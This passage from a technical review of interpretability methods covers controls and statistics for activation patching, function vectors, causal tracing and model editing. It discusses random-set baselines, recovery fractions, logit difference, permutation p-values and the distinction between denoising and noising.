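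| Model, misleading text and problem set | Clean | Random | Zeros | Clean, another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle, MATH-500 | 28% | 24% | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle, GSM8K | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B, riddle, GSM8K | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Llama3-8B, wrong worked examples, GSM8K | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |

The clean activation recovered 28%, but a random vector recovered 24% and zeros recovered 18%. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing a run that would have produced the wrong answer, rather than from a solution carried by the clean activation. In Wessel's experiment, a prompt with no examples doesn't contain the rule, so a disturbance can't uncover the correct answer. Random vectors are thus an especially important control when the recipient prompt contains enough information for the model to succeed.

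The second row shows why the length of the control vector matters. The clean activation seems to double the recovery rate when compared with zeros, from 20% to 40%, but it has no advantage over a random vector whose entries have the same standard deviation.

Using an activation from another layer gives mixed results. For Llama3-8B, it worked about as well as the clean activation when the misleading text was a riddle, but when the text consisted of wrong worked examples, it recovered only 12%, compared with 52% for zeros. The low recovery could be partly due to the vector's norm, because the norm of the residual stream often grows with depth. Rescaling the vector to the usual norm at the receiving layer would control for this.

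### Donors with other items or another task

If the claim is that the swapped content carries the task, a donor from the same task with different items should still work. If the claim is that it carries information about one item, only the donor with the matching item should work.

In Wessel's experiment, the recipient prompt had one example, and the swap covered a group of heads thought to apply the rule. In Llama 3.1-8B, the swap raised accuracy on ABA from 59.5% to 83.0%, whether or not the donor prompt shared any words with the recipient. In Gemma 2-2B, it raised accuracy from 16.5% to 70.5% with shared words and to 54.0% without them. About a third of the gain in Gemma therefore depended in some way on shared words.

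In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) tested content that should be specific to an item. The recipient prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning, such as "small means big", and asks for a synonym of "small". The usual meaning favours "tiny", which reduces the model's preference for "big". The donor prompt replaces "small" with a neutral word, which has no familiar synonym to interfere. Wang copied the residual stream from the donor to the recipient at three tokens: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the same word in the question. In five small models, this restored nearly all of the lost preference, with average recovery fractions between 0.92 and 1.06.

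When the donor was another item of the same kind, recovery averaged between −0.58 and −4.16, depending on the model. A negative value means the swap reduced the preference for the right answer even further. Wang repeated this with 50 random reassignments of donors to items in each model, and recovery was negative even for the best one. Replacing only the activation at the new meaning with that of another item also lowered recovery in all 142 cases.

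When the two answers were scored separately, the logit of the familiar synonym, "tiny", fell whether or not the donor matched the item, but the logit of the new meaning fell much further with the wrong donor than with the matched one. Reporting only the drop for "tiny" would have made the failed swaps look successful.

But the wrong donor's prompt usually gives a different new meaning too. If it says that "hot" means "cold", the swap inserts an activation for "cold" where the recipient needs one for "big". The result can't show whether the activation links "big" to the word being defined or just identifies the word "big". Wang notes that a donor with the same new meaning but a different defined word would distinguish these possibilities.

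Using a donor from another task directly tests whether the task matters. Wessel's two rules suit this test because both apply to any two words. Wessel swapped content from either an ABA donor or an ABB donor into the same two-word prompt. The model tended to repeat the first word after the ABA swap and the second after the ABB swap. Both donors had ten examples in the same layout, so the layout can't explain the difference.

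### Equal fitting effort

Researchers often choose a layer, an intervention strength or a set of heads by trying several and keeping the best. Comparing the result with a random site is unfair unless the random site gets the same search. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which putting equal effort into the random sites reverses the conclusion.

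They first repeated inference-time intervention (ITI), a method for making a model's answers more truthful. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

1. For each head, they trained a linear probe to predict from the head's output whether a given answer was true. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
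2. They subtracted each selected head's average output on false answers from its average on true ones. They added a multiple of this difference to the head's output while the model wrote its own answers.
3. Two judge models scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main measure was the product of the two scores, so a model couldn't do well by avoiding the question.
4. They did the same with 16 random sets of 16 heads, at a range of strengths.

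The selected heads scored much higher than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. On its own, this result looks like strong evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

However, the method favours the selected heads in a second way. The edit in step 2 needs a clear difference between a head's outputs on true and false answers, and step 1 selects heads for that property. At a random head, the estimated difference may be mostly noise. The random heads therefore received a worse edit, so their low scores don't show that they are worse places to intervene.

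To give every site a good edit, Wang and Veitch trained one on pairs of true and false answers, using a method that normally fine-tunes whole models. If $S$ is the chosen set of heads, the edit adds the following to the residual stream after layer $\ell$'s attention:

$$\Delta_\ell = \langle a^{\ell}, o^{\ell} \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W^{(\ell,h)}\, b^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $o^{\ell}$ contains the outputs of all the heads in layer $\ell$, and $W^{(\ell,h)}$ maps head $h$'s output into the residual stream. Training adjusts the vectors $b^{(\ell,h)}$, which set the direction of the edit, and $a^{\ell}$, which sets its strength for each input.

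With this edit, training the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads. Many of the random sets did equally well, though the same sets had done badly in step 4. Wang and Veitch then drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five matched the edit of the whole model, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

Five of the 24 sampled heads (21%) sufficed, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 40%. If the sample is representative, between about 95 and 415 of the 1,024 heads would each suffice alone. The other 19 sampled heads fell short, so the choice of head still matters. Training an edit separately at each of the 16 selected heads would show whether more than one in five of them succeed.

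The edits are also less local than "a single head" suggests. The formula restricts what the edit writes, $b$, to the chosen heads, but $a$, which sets the edit's strength, can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Wang and Veitch mention that a constant strength could replace this term, which would make the test stricter.

### What a site can do and what it normally carries

A defender of localization can reasonably reply that an optimised edit tests what a site can be made to do, while the hypothesis concerns what the site normally carries. All heads write into the same residual stream, and later layers respond to its contents regardless of which head wrote them. With enough training, a head that has nothing to do with truthfulness could therefore carry a useful signal. So success at random heads doesn't show that the selected heads carry no information about truth, and the accuracy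 of probes on the selected heads suggests that they do carry some.

The same reply also means that an optimised edit's success isn't evidence *for* localization. If such an edit works at many unrelated heads, its success at the selected ones doesn't distinguish them. This supports Wang and Veitch's main conclusion, that successful edits provide little or no evidence about where a behaviour is encoded. They also say that localization "clearly fails" in their example, which is too strong if it means that no small group of heads normally produces the behaviour. In their discussion, they more carefully separate the trivial claim that an edit at some location can change the behaviour from the claim that the location is unique or necessary, and they allow for useful claims in between.

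The selected heads still gave slightly better multiple-choice scores than the random heads under the optimised edits, though the advantage was smaller than with ITI. These scores compare the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed true and false answers. A model can rank a true answer above a false one and still write something else, because both may be unlikely. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads might have a special role in what the model "knows" but not in what it writes, though they don't consider their results rigorous evidence for this.

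Swapping in a donor's own activations is less prone to this problem because the activations have no trained parameters, but searching over masks, layers or strengths reintroduces it. A matched control for SITE would be a mask trained within a random half of the heads, with the same number of steps and the same training questions.

### Localization and editing

Earlier work had found a similar gap for factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit in order to change a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured the tracing effect of each fact at several layers. They then used Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, to make the model give a false answer instead. The rewrite score is the rise in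 the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{false}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}$$

At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

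These percentages need careful interpretation because the high rewrite scores left little variation within most layers for tracing to predict. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to fully explain it. The high scores also show, as the optimised edits at random heads do, that a fitted edit can succeed at many sites, including ones where tracing effects are small.

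Tracing results did relate to editing success when the two tasks were more alike. In a variant called Fact Forcing, the edit had to raise the probability of the *correct* answer while noise obscured the subject, as in tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer for each fact.

Later work suggests that the relationship depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares layers instead of individual facts. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested, and the correlation was 0.33. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a flaw specific to tracing is unlikely to explain the low correlation in Dream. *Does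 Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for removing knowledge from a model.

Researchers still cannot reliably tell in advance when localization will help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses records of supervisors correcting AI agents to decide which parts of a model to edit, and compares this with training the model to imitate the corrections. In tests on five model families, none of the measurements that take little compute predicted which approach would work better. In one model, the outcome changed with the random seed.

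### A p-value from random sets

Random component sets can also provide a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the selected set is no better than a random set of the same size and layer distribution.

1. Select the components on one group of prompts and measure their effect, $T_0$, on different prompts.
2. Draw $B$ random sets with the same number of components in each layer. Draw from all the components, including the selected ones.
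3. Measure the effects $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on the same prompts with the same donors. If the selected set had its best strength chosen from ten, choose the best of ten for each random set too.
4. Count the random sets that did at least as well as the selected set, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_0\}}{B + 1}$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the selected set as one of the draws. Under the null hypothesis, that set is equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ sets. If 4 of 999 random sets do at least as well as the selected set, $p = 5/1000 = 0.005$. The same formula works for random sets of layers in a weight swap.

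With $B$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 16 sets can't give one below 1/17, or about 0.06. Wang and Veitch's 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ must therefore come from a different kind of test, with further assumptions about how the scores vary. Ma and colleagues used three random draws, which can't give a p-value below 0.25 however large the gap is. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19. Layer matching can also limit the p-value. Gemma 2-2B has eight heads per layer, so a single head has only eight possible layer-matched draws, including itself, and an exact test can't give a p-value below 1/8.

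Suppose a researcher trains an edit at one promising head and it matches the edit of the whole model. Wang and Veitch found that edits at five of 24 random heads did that too, so $p = (1+5)/(24+1) = 0.24$. An almost perfect edit would then be weak evidence that the head is special.

Wessel used a different permutation test to find heads with a real effect. Each round randomly flipped the sign of each prompt pair's score, recalculated every head's average and recorded the largest. After 5,000 rounds, a head counted as significant if its actual average exceeded 95% of these maxima. This corrects for testing many heads, but the heads that pass can still do no better as a group than a random set from the same layers.

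Comparisons between donors need a paired test. Tai ran the clean and random vectors on the same problems, took the difference for each problem, and resampled the problems 5,000 times to get a confidence interval for the average difference. Tai also chose the layer on one set of problems and kept that layer for the audit on other problems. This matters because the layer that scores best on a small sample does so partly by luck. For Qwen2.5-7B with riddles, recovery was 60% on the 30 problems used to choose the layer and 40% on 100 new ones.

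In the setting where the clean vector recovered 28% and the random one 24%, the interval for the difference ran from −12 to +20 points. The intervals for comparing the clean vector with zeros and with another layer's content also included a difference of 0. An advantage of 20 points for the clean vector over the random one would still fit the data, so these results don't show that the vectors are equivalent. Tai fixes a margin of 25 points beforehand and checks whether the whole interval lies below it. But the clean vector recovered only 28 points, so this margin would treat nearly the entire effect as negligible. Setting the margin as a fraction of the clean vector's effect would avoid this problem.

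## Reading a change in accuracy

A gain of 20 points means little without knowing how much accuracy there was to gain. Researchers therefore often report the recovery fraction $R$, the gain divided by the gap between the two unmodified runs. In SITE's case, the recipient is the model with no examples in its prompt and the donor is the same model with ten. Swapping the selected heads gives, over the 57 tasks,

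$$R = \frac{88.9 - 9.9}{76.8 - 9.9} = \frac{79.0}{66.9} \approx 118\%$$

The figures Park and colleagues report for other benchmarks also give values above 100%, with 107% on MMLU-Pro and 128% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

### Recovery above 100%

A value above 100% means that the donor run was not an upper limit. Park and colleagues trained SITE's mask on correct answers, but the donor run had no such training. A fairer upper limit is the accuracy of a model that has also learned from labelled answers. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, reached 86.8% on the same tasks. Measured against that, recovery is 103%, so most of the excess over 100% disappears.

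Some components may also have lowered the donor run's accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently work against the right answer. A swap that includes the helpful heads but leaves these out can give higher accuracy than the donor run. More seriously, they point out that a researcher who finds only half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may still measure full recovery.

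The result also depends on the values a researcher gives to the rest of the model. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a circuit's score can go above 100% or below 0%, depending on what replaces the components outside the circuit.

The fraction also becomes unstable when the two unmodified runs have similar accuracy. When the task was to pick the alphabetically first of five words, accuracy was 16.7% with no examples, 21.1% with ten, and 84.8% after the swap. Recovery is therefore 68.1/4.4, or about 1,550%. A few tasks like this would dominate an average of recovery fractions, so it is safer to average the accuracies before computing the fraction and to report them next to it.

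### Gains that come from producing a valid answer

ANLI gives the model two texts and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Swapping SITE's selected heads raised accuracy from 0.0% to 46.9%, but picking one of the three labels at random would score about 33%, so only about 14 of the 47 points exceed what guessing would give. The unmodified model presumably scored zero because it didn't answer with a label, so much of the gain may not reflect a new ability.

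Two rival methods, prompt tuning and task vectors, each scored 33.2%, about what a model would get by always giving the same label. Function vectors scored 0.0%. The 33-point gap between task vectors and function vectors may therefore come entirely from producing a valid label and have nothing to do with inference.

Using 33.3% as the floor raises the recovery fraction from 107% to 127%, because the ten-example run, at 44.0%, was also only 11 points above guessing. The corrected fraction refers to a small gain in choosing between labels rather than a large gain in doing the task.

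The 14-point figure assumes that every output was a valid label. If only 90% were, accuracy on the valid outputs would be 52%, and the evidence for inference would be stronger. Reporting the share of valid labels separately would show whether the assumption holds. A researcher could also compare the probabilities of the three labels in the untouched run, to see whether the right label was already the most probable of the three even when the model did not output it.

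### Separating content from sites

The recovery fraction describes one cell of A(q, c, s), but attributing the result to the content or the sites requires at least four. The last three columns of the table below give invented numbers for three imaginary experiments. In all three, the questions are about capitals, the other task is naming a country's currency, and accuracy without a swap is 5%.

| Content | Sites | Potent content | Matched sites | Task in the mask |
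|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Capitals | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Capitals | Currencies | 76% | 14% | 14% |
| Currencies | Capitals | 10% | 10% | 74% |
| Currencies | Currencies | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| **Content effect** | | 69 | 38 | 5 |
| **Site effect** | | 3 | 34 | 65 |
| **Interaction** | | 2 | 64 | 2 |

Write $o$ for the other task. The content effect is the average gain from using the right content, and the site effect is the average gain from using the right sites:

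$$\text{content} = \tfrac12\big[A(q,q,q) + A(q,q,o) - A(q,o,q) - A(q,o,o)\big]$$

$$\text{site} = \tfrac12\big[A(q,q,q) + A(q,o,q) - A(q,q,o) - A(q,o,o)\big]$$

The interaction measures how much more the sites matter when the content is right:

$$\text{interaction} = \big[A(q,q,q) - A(q,q,o)\big] - \big[A(q,o,q) - A(q,o,o)\big]$$

The matched result is 80% in all three experiments. In "potent content", the vector works almost equally well at both sets of sites, so the 80% is not evidence about location. In "task in the mask", the sites produce the right answer even with currency content, which suggests that the choice of sites supplies the task. Only "matched sites" supports a claim about location, because success requires capital content at capital sites.

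Even that pattern is incomplete evidence that the two tasks use different sites, because the capital sites might be better places to inject anything, or the currency mask might damage the model. The researcher also needs the same four cells for currency questions. If the tasks do use different sites, currency content should work best at the currency sites.

Park and colleagues report only the first two rows of such a table, so the collapse they found when they used the verb mask on adjectives fits both "matched sites" and "task in the mask".

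An interaction in accuracy can also come from the accuracy scale itself. If the right content and the right sites each independently add 2.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer, starting from −3, the four accuracies are 4.7%, 37.8%, 37.8% and 88.1%. This gives an interaction of about 17 points, even though the two effects on the log-odds are additive. An interaction of 64 points is much harder to explain this way, but a modest one needs to be checked in log-odds.

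### Changes that accuracy can't register

A model's answer changes only when another token overtakes the leading one. Suppose the right answer trails by 4 logits and swapping any of three heads adds 1.5. Swapping one head leaves the right answer 2.5 behind, swapping two leaves it 1 behind, and swapping all three puts it 0.5 ahead. Testing the heads one at a time therefore shows no effect on accuracy for any of them. If two have already been swapped, the third seems responsible for the whole change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of both errors and recommend continuous measures for exploratory searches. They consider accuracy better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis, where the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

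Cheng and Zhang found 0% transfer with single positions, but they counted only complete outputs. A single position could have shifted the model towards the donor's answer without changing the output. The logits of the two competing answers would show whether it did.

Differences between models can have the same cause. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations that a model gets right except for one wrong plus or minus sign. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream. This flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in integration by parts in Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4, although the sign becomes fixed in the last quarter of the layers in both models.

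Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a researcher who finds where a model makes a decision still doesn't know whether intervening there can change it. The flip rates support this as practical advice. However, Phi-4's chosen sign led by a median of 17.8 logits, several times the lead in the other models. A 5-logit shift toward the other sign would reverse a lead of 4 but not one of 17.8. The flip rate therefore depends on both the strength of the intervention and the size of the initial lead. Agarwal and colleagues also found that Phi-4 spreads the decision over about 15 layers, so the size of the lead probably doesn't fully explain its flip rate. Reporting how far the lead moved in each model would help separate the effect of the intervention from the effect of the initial lead.

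### Probability and logit difference

Probability reflects small changes in the logits, but the same change has a larger effect in the middle of the probability range than near its ends. Adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 27% to 73%. A component's apparent importance therefore depends on what the rest of the model already predicts. Measuring the difference between two logits avoids this problem. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component's contribution to that difference is roughly the same size whatever the baseline.

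Zhang and Nanda (2023) made an early comparison of these measures in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and found that the choice of measure can change which token looks important. They swapped MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

| How they spoiled the recipient prompt | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
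|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token appears more important when the effect is measured by probability, and the middle tokens appear more important when it is measured by logit difference. The same runs could therefore support opposite claims about where the model processes the fact.

Probability can also hide harmful components because it can't fall below zero. In the task about Mary and John, one head of GPT-2 small lowers the score of the right name. The spoiled prompt gave that name a probability of only 0.03, so no swap could reduce it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027. This head lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they detected it with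 logit difference but not with probability.

Their results also depended on how they corrupted the prompt. The peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a replacement subject. They suspect that noise disrupts the model more broadly. On clean prompts about Mary and John, the heads that copy the name gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct one. Noise split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), whereas replacing a name with the other one reversed which name got more attention. Restoring an earlier group of heads then recovered 104% of the logit difference after a replacement but only 49% after noise. A recovery fraction therefore depends on both runs being compared, including how the prompt was corrupted.

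Logit difference has a flaw of its own, which is that damage can look like partial success. Take the prompts about the two landmarks, with invented logits:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor (Eiffel Tower) | 14 | 8 | +6 |
| Recipient (Colosseum) | 8 | 14 | −6 |
| Recipient after a damaging swap | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The swap has transferred no information about Paris, yet the recovery fraction is 6/12, or 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference more than any other single measure, but for this reason they advise checking the two logits separately. In a cross-task experiment, these would be the logits for the donor task's answer and the recipient task's answer.

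### Differences in the tokens scored

A difference between tasks may come from the kind of token that each task asks for. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, show how this can imitate a difference between layers. They didn't swap content between tasks. They blended the output of every layer in the first or last third of a model with that layer's average, at a strength of 20%, and measured the loss of accuracy $D$ on maths solutions and on encyclopedia articles. Their main measure is

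$$\big[D_{\text{early}}(\text{maths}) - D_{\text{early}}(\text{articles})\big] - \big[D_{\text{late}}(\text{maths}) - D_{\text{late}}(\text{articles})\big]$$

A positive value suggests that early layers are especially important for maths. The value was positive in all five models tested. For three of these models, the results were then separated by the type of token the model had to predict.

| Tokens scored | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
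|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Blank spaces only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| All except blank spaces | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

Blank spaces made up 8–10% of the scored tokens in the maths solutions and under 3% in the articles. Removing them reversed the sign in all three models. Matching the maths solutions to the articles' mix of token types reversed it in two of the three.

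Blending the late layers made the models predict a blank space at 70–91% of positions in the maths solutions, whatever the right token was. Accuracy on blank spaces, which are common in the solutions, rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The late intervention had damaged the models but raised their accuracy on this one token. This made the early layers look more important by comparison, for a reason that had little to do with mathematics.

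The setting is unusual because the model had to predict the token three places ahead instead of the next one. On next-token prediction with a different kind of blend, Li and colleagues found a small positive effect for ordinary words, but it mostly disappeared once they accounted for how many of those words the unmodified model predicted correctly. An intervention lowers accuracy by making correct answers wrong, so accuracy can fall further on a task where it starts higher.

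Cross-task swaps can have both problems. If one task's answers are digits and the other's are words, an intervention that makes the model more likely to output digits will seem to affect the tasks differently. Scoring each type of answer separately takes almost no extra work, because the researcher already has the outputs.

Answers of different lengths cause a related difficulty. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured whether certain numbers and animals promote each other in a model's output. Two Qwen models split numbers into digits, so a score has to combine several tokens. Adding the tokens' log probabilities gave correlations of −0.10 and −0.16, but averaging them gave +0.10 and +0.23. When Velmurugan standardised the scores within numbers of the same length, the averaged correlations became −0.05 and −0.03, which shows that the positive values had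 come from differences between short and long numbers.

### Estimating donor and recipient influence together

The main experiment in the same paper offers a way to separate transfer from damage. In each prompt, Velmurugan told Llama-3.1 that it loved a particular number, then had it name its favourite animal. For each of 18 animals, the score $z$ was the animal's logit minus the average logit of the other 17. Velmurugan formed 128 pairs of numbers and swapped the residual stream at the last token between the two prompts in each pair.

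The first analysis used subtraction, and it failed a permutation control, a test in which the researcher shuffles the donors so that they no longer match the results. The donor and outcome measures both contained the recipient's score. A simple version shows why that matters. Suppose a researcher relates the change $z_{\text{swap}} - z_r$ to the gap $z_d - z_r$. If the swap works perfectly, $z_{\text{swap}} = z_d$. Now replace the donor in the second expression with an unrelated one, $d'$. The slope should be zero, but if all the scores are independent and have the same variance, it is

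$$\frac{\text{Cov}(z_d - z_r,\; z_{d'} - z_r)}{\text{Var}(z_{d'} - z_r)} = \frac{\text{Var}(z_r)}{2\,\text{Var}(z_r)} = \frac12$$

A donor that had no part in the swap appears to have half of the control. Velmurugan replaced the subtraction with a regression before collecting the data for the main comparison:

$$z_{\text{swap}} = \alpha + \beta\, z_d + \gamma\, z_r + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta$ measures how closely the result follows the donor when the recipient's score stays fixed, and $\gamma$ measures how much of the recipient's influence remains. A swap that does nothing gives $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, and a complete transfer gives $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. A swap that erases the score without transferring anything gives zero for both, so it can't be mistaken for a half-successful transfer the way it was with Paris and Rome.

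| Depth of swap | 8B: donor β | 8B: recipient γ | 70B: donor β | 70B: recipient γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| About 97% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In every row the two coefficients add up to roughly 1, which suggests that the donor's influence replaced the recipient's and that the swap did little general damage. Shuffled donors now had coefficients near zero, and writing a run's own state back changed nothing. The donor values near the end would approach 1 in any swap of the last token's final state, so the useful finding is the difference at half depth, though it comes from a single pair of models.

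### Small samples and chosen layers

Many reported zeros are compatible with a real effect. With no successes in $n$ trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for proportions) is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The upper limit is 28% for 0 out of 10 and 7% for 0 out of 50. Cheng and Zhang tested most of their task pairs on ten questions, so a reported 0% for one pair doesn't rule out transfer on a quarter of questions. Higher scores are also uncertain. On ten questions each, they found 90% transfer in one model (interval 60–98%) and 40% in another (17–69%). Agarwal and colleagues' 13 flips out of 14 give an interval of 69–99%.

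These intervals also assume that the questions are independent. Questions that share a template or a set of worked examples tend to succeed and fail together. If $n$ questions come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Fifty questions spread over five templates, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions from the same template, give about as much information as 14 independent questions. Resampling whole templates is better than resampling questions here. Velmurugan similarly resampled both animals and pairs of numbers. Park and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.19 points for SITE's average over the 57 tasks, but this measures variation across three random seeds, not how much the average would change with a different collection of tasks.

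Choosing the best layer biases the reported score upward, and no such interval accounts for this. Suppose a model has 28 layers and a swap has a true success rate of 20% at each one. If a researcher tests each layer on ten questions, and the results are independent across layers, there is a 61% chance that at least one layer will score 50% or more. In practice, researchers test all layers on the same questions, which makes the results less independent and usually reduces the bias, but the best layer's score will still tend to be too high.

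Tai avoided this bias by choosing the layer on separate problems. Agarwal and colleagues chose their layers on 1,000 cases, fixed the criteria for success, and then tested 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 checks they set in advance, 23 passed, and they report the six failures. *Weight Patching* (2026) takes its task directions from one set of examples and uses another for evaluation. By contrast, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) includes each case's highest recovery across layers in its summary. It also gives averages over all layers, which measure how widely an effect extends rather than how strong it can be. Llama models averaged about 0.28 and one Gemma model 0.10, although Gemma did better when the researchers injected function vectors in the ordinary way.

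### The best layer for injection

Even a reliable peak doesn't mark the layer where the information first appears. An injected vector has to be in a form that later layers can use, with enough layers left to use it, and it has to compete with whatever the recipient has already computed. Accuracy peaks at the layer where the combination of these conditions is most favourable. Cheng and Zhang could read the task from the examples by layer 4, but of the layers they tried, transfer was highest at layer 8.

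A component can transfer information successfully without being its source, because it has already received the donor's results from every earlier layer, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured reading and injection separately in three models that process text, sound and images. They trained linear probes to identify emotions in each layer, then added emotion vectors to one layer at a time.

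| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The peaks are 7 to 10 layers apart, and their order in MiniCPM-o is the reverse of that in the other two models. But the distance between peaks can exaggerate the disagreement. In Qwen, the probe had reached 95% of its highest accuracy by layer 20, so the best layer for injection was also a good one for reading. The injection peak also moved from layer 18 to layer 20 when Wang and colleagues increased the injection strength.

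The main claim is that injection in the middle-to-late layers is about 26 times as effective as at the best layer for reading. This ratio compares injection at four layers, which raised the probability of joy by 0.549, with injection at one layer, which raised it by 0.021. With a single layer in both cases, the ratio is about 7. The intervals for both single layers include zero (the better layer's runs from −0.004 to 0.313), so neither ratio means much. A later sweep with more samples found a clear peak in the middle-to-late layers, which is better evidence for the difference.

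Wang and colleagues suggest that injection works best at layers where a probe can decode the emotion and enough later layers remain. They fitted two thresholds for each model to predict its peak layer. The prediction was exact for Qwen, off by one layer for Phi-4 and off by nine for MiniCPM-o. Because each prediction relied on two fitted thresholds, the results for Qwen and Phi-4 are weak support, and the error for MiniCPM-o suggests that something else matters.

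The apparent location also depends on the kind of intervention. In experiments on syntax, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that pushing activations along a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength tested, while swapping whole activations had an effect at particular layers. In Velmurugan's 70B model, the donor's state largely controlled the answer at half depth, but a readout using the model's own unembedding step reached half of its final strength only at about 74% of the depth. Later layers could evidently use the information before that readout could detect it, which reverses the usual order. A different readout might have detected it earlier, so any report of where information first appears has to include the method used to detect it.

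## Replacing a component and removing it

A function vector can restore a task even if the model doesn't need the heads it came from. To test whether the model needs a component, a researcher can take a run that succeeds and either replace the component's output with content from a run that fails or remove the output. These two interventions can give different results for the same component.

### Denoising and noising

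*Denoising* and *noising* both use a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted one, which it doesn't. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the right answer returns. Noising does the reverse to see whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, and so is the step that ranks heads for function vectors, because it restores one head at a time in a prompt with shuffled answers.

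Two toy circuits show how the results can differ. Heads A and B each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first circuit either head is enough, and in the second the model needs both. If $a$ and $b$ are the two outputs, the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is

$$y_{\text{either}} = 6\max(a,b) - 3, \qquad y_{\text{both}} = 6\min(a,b) - 3$$

| Run | Either head is enough | The model needs both |
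|---|---|---|
| Clean | +3 | +3 |
| Corrupted | −3 | −3 |
| Corrupted, with A or B from the clean run | +3 | −3 |
| Corrupted, with both from the clean run | +3 | +3 |
| Clean, with A or B from the corrupted run | +3 | −3 |
| Clean, with A or B set to zero | +3 | −3 |
| Clean, with both from the corrupted run | −3 | −3 |

When either head is enough, denoising one head at a time finds both, while noising and zeroing find neither. When the model needs both, noising and zeroing find both heads and denoising finds neither. (Zeroing agrees with noising only because these heads happen to write 0 on the corrupted prompt.)

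So a head may contribute to the task even if removing it has no effect. In the first circuit, a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither head matters, even though they are the only components that produce the answer. Noising the heads in pairs would correct this, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and a third redundant head would hide the effect again. Denoising can instead miss a head that helps only in combination with another, because its indirect effect can be near zero. The head would then be left out of a function vector.

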